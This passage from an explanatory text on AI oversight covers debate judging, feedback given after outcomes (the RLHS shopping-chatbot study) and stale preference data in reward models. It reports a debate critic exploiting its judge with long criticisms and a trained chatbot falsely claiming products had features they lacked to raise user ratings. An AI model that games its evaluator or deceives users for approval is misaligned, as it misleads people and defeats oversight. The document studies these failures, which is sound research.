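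An unrestrained critic also exploited the judge, winning almost every debate with long criticisms, so the team limited criticisms to 150 words. The experiment, which had no human judges, shows that a better procedure can protect a fixed judge, at least for a time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which every method of oversight, including debate, succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

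### Feedback after the consequences

Raters can also wait until they have seen what an answer led to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products while the user could not. A larger language model played the user and compared pairs of conversations, either immediately after choosing whether to buy or after learning whether the product it had bought met its needs.

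During training with immediate feedback, the user's satisfaction rose while the real benefit to the user fell. One policy claimed that products had a feature they lacked. A study with 200 people then tested two trained chatbots. The measure of benefit is −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

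| Training feedback | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Real benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same before the outcome. Another round of immediate ratings would therefore have given developers little reason to prefer the honest one, even if a reward model predicted those ratings perfectly.

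This method assumes that raters can recognise a good outcome even if they could not predict it. It also needs outcomes that occur soon or that developers can simulate. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can be somewhat inaccurate, provided the policy's claims do not affect the simulator's predictions, because raising false hopes then does not increase the policy's reward. People can easily check whether a product has a feature, but the consequences of career advice may take years to appear, and people rarely learn what the alternative would have brought. In the study, those who bought nothing received no further information.

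### Comparisons that go out of date

A stored comparison records what someone preferred on the day they made it. Standards change as people get used to AI systems, learn new facts or receive new instructions from developers. If developers pool all past data, the reward model may fit a standard that nobody holds anymore.

Suppose developers have three old batches of 1,000 comparisons in which 70% of raters preferred answer A to answer B, and a new batch of 1,000 in which only 30% did. Raters chose A in 60% of all the comparisons, so a reward model trained on all four batches scores A about 0.41 higher. A model that matched raters' current preferences would score B about 0.85 higher. The trained model still favours A because the old comparisons outnumber the new ones, which are correct.

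*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes a version of DPO that gives older comparisons less weight. *Controllable AI* (2026) reports that this version's losses have a mathematical limit when preferences drift, while standard DPO gets worse. In the example, halving each batch's weight for every round of age reduces A's share to 49%, which puts B slightly ahead.

With those weights, discounting reduces the 4,000 comparisons to the equivalent of about 2,650 equally weighted ones. If standards have not changed, developers lose that evidence without gaining anything. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping every comparison, but their simulated rater never changed its standards. In *PEARL* (2026), three quarters of the simulated users changed their preferences. Afterward, a learner that kept relying on its old predictions recovered more slowly than one that explored, and it was still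 3.6 points behind at the end.

Age is only a rough guide to which comparisons to discount, because judgments about whether a proof is valid should last, while judgments about tone may not. Developers can check by having current raters rejudge a sample of old pairs. If the new judgments match the old ones about as often as two raters normally agree, the old data are still usable. If they match much less often on one kind of question, developers can discount those comparisons and keep the rest.
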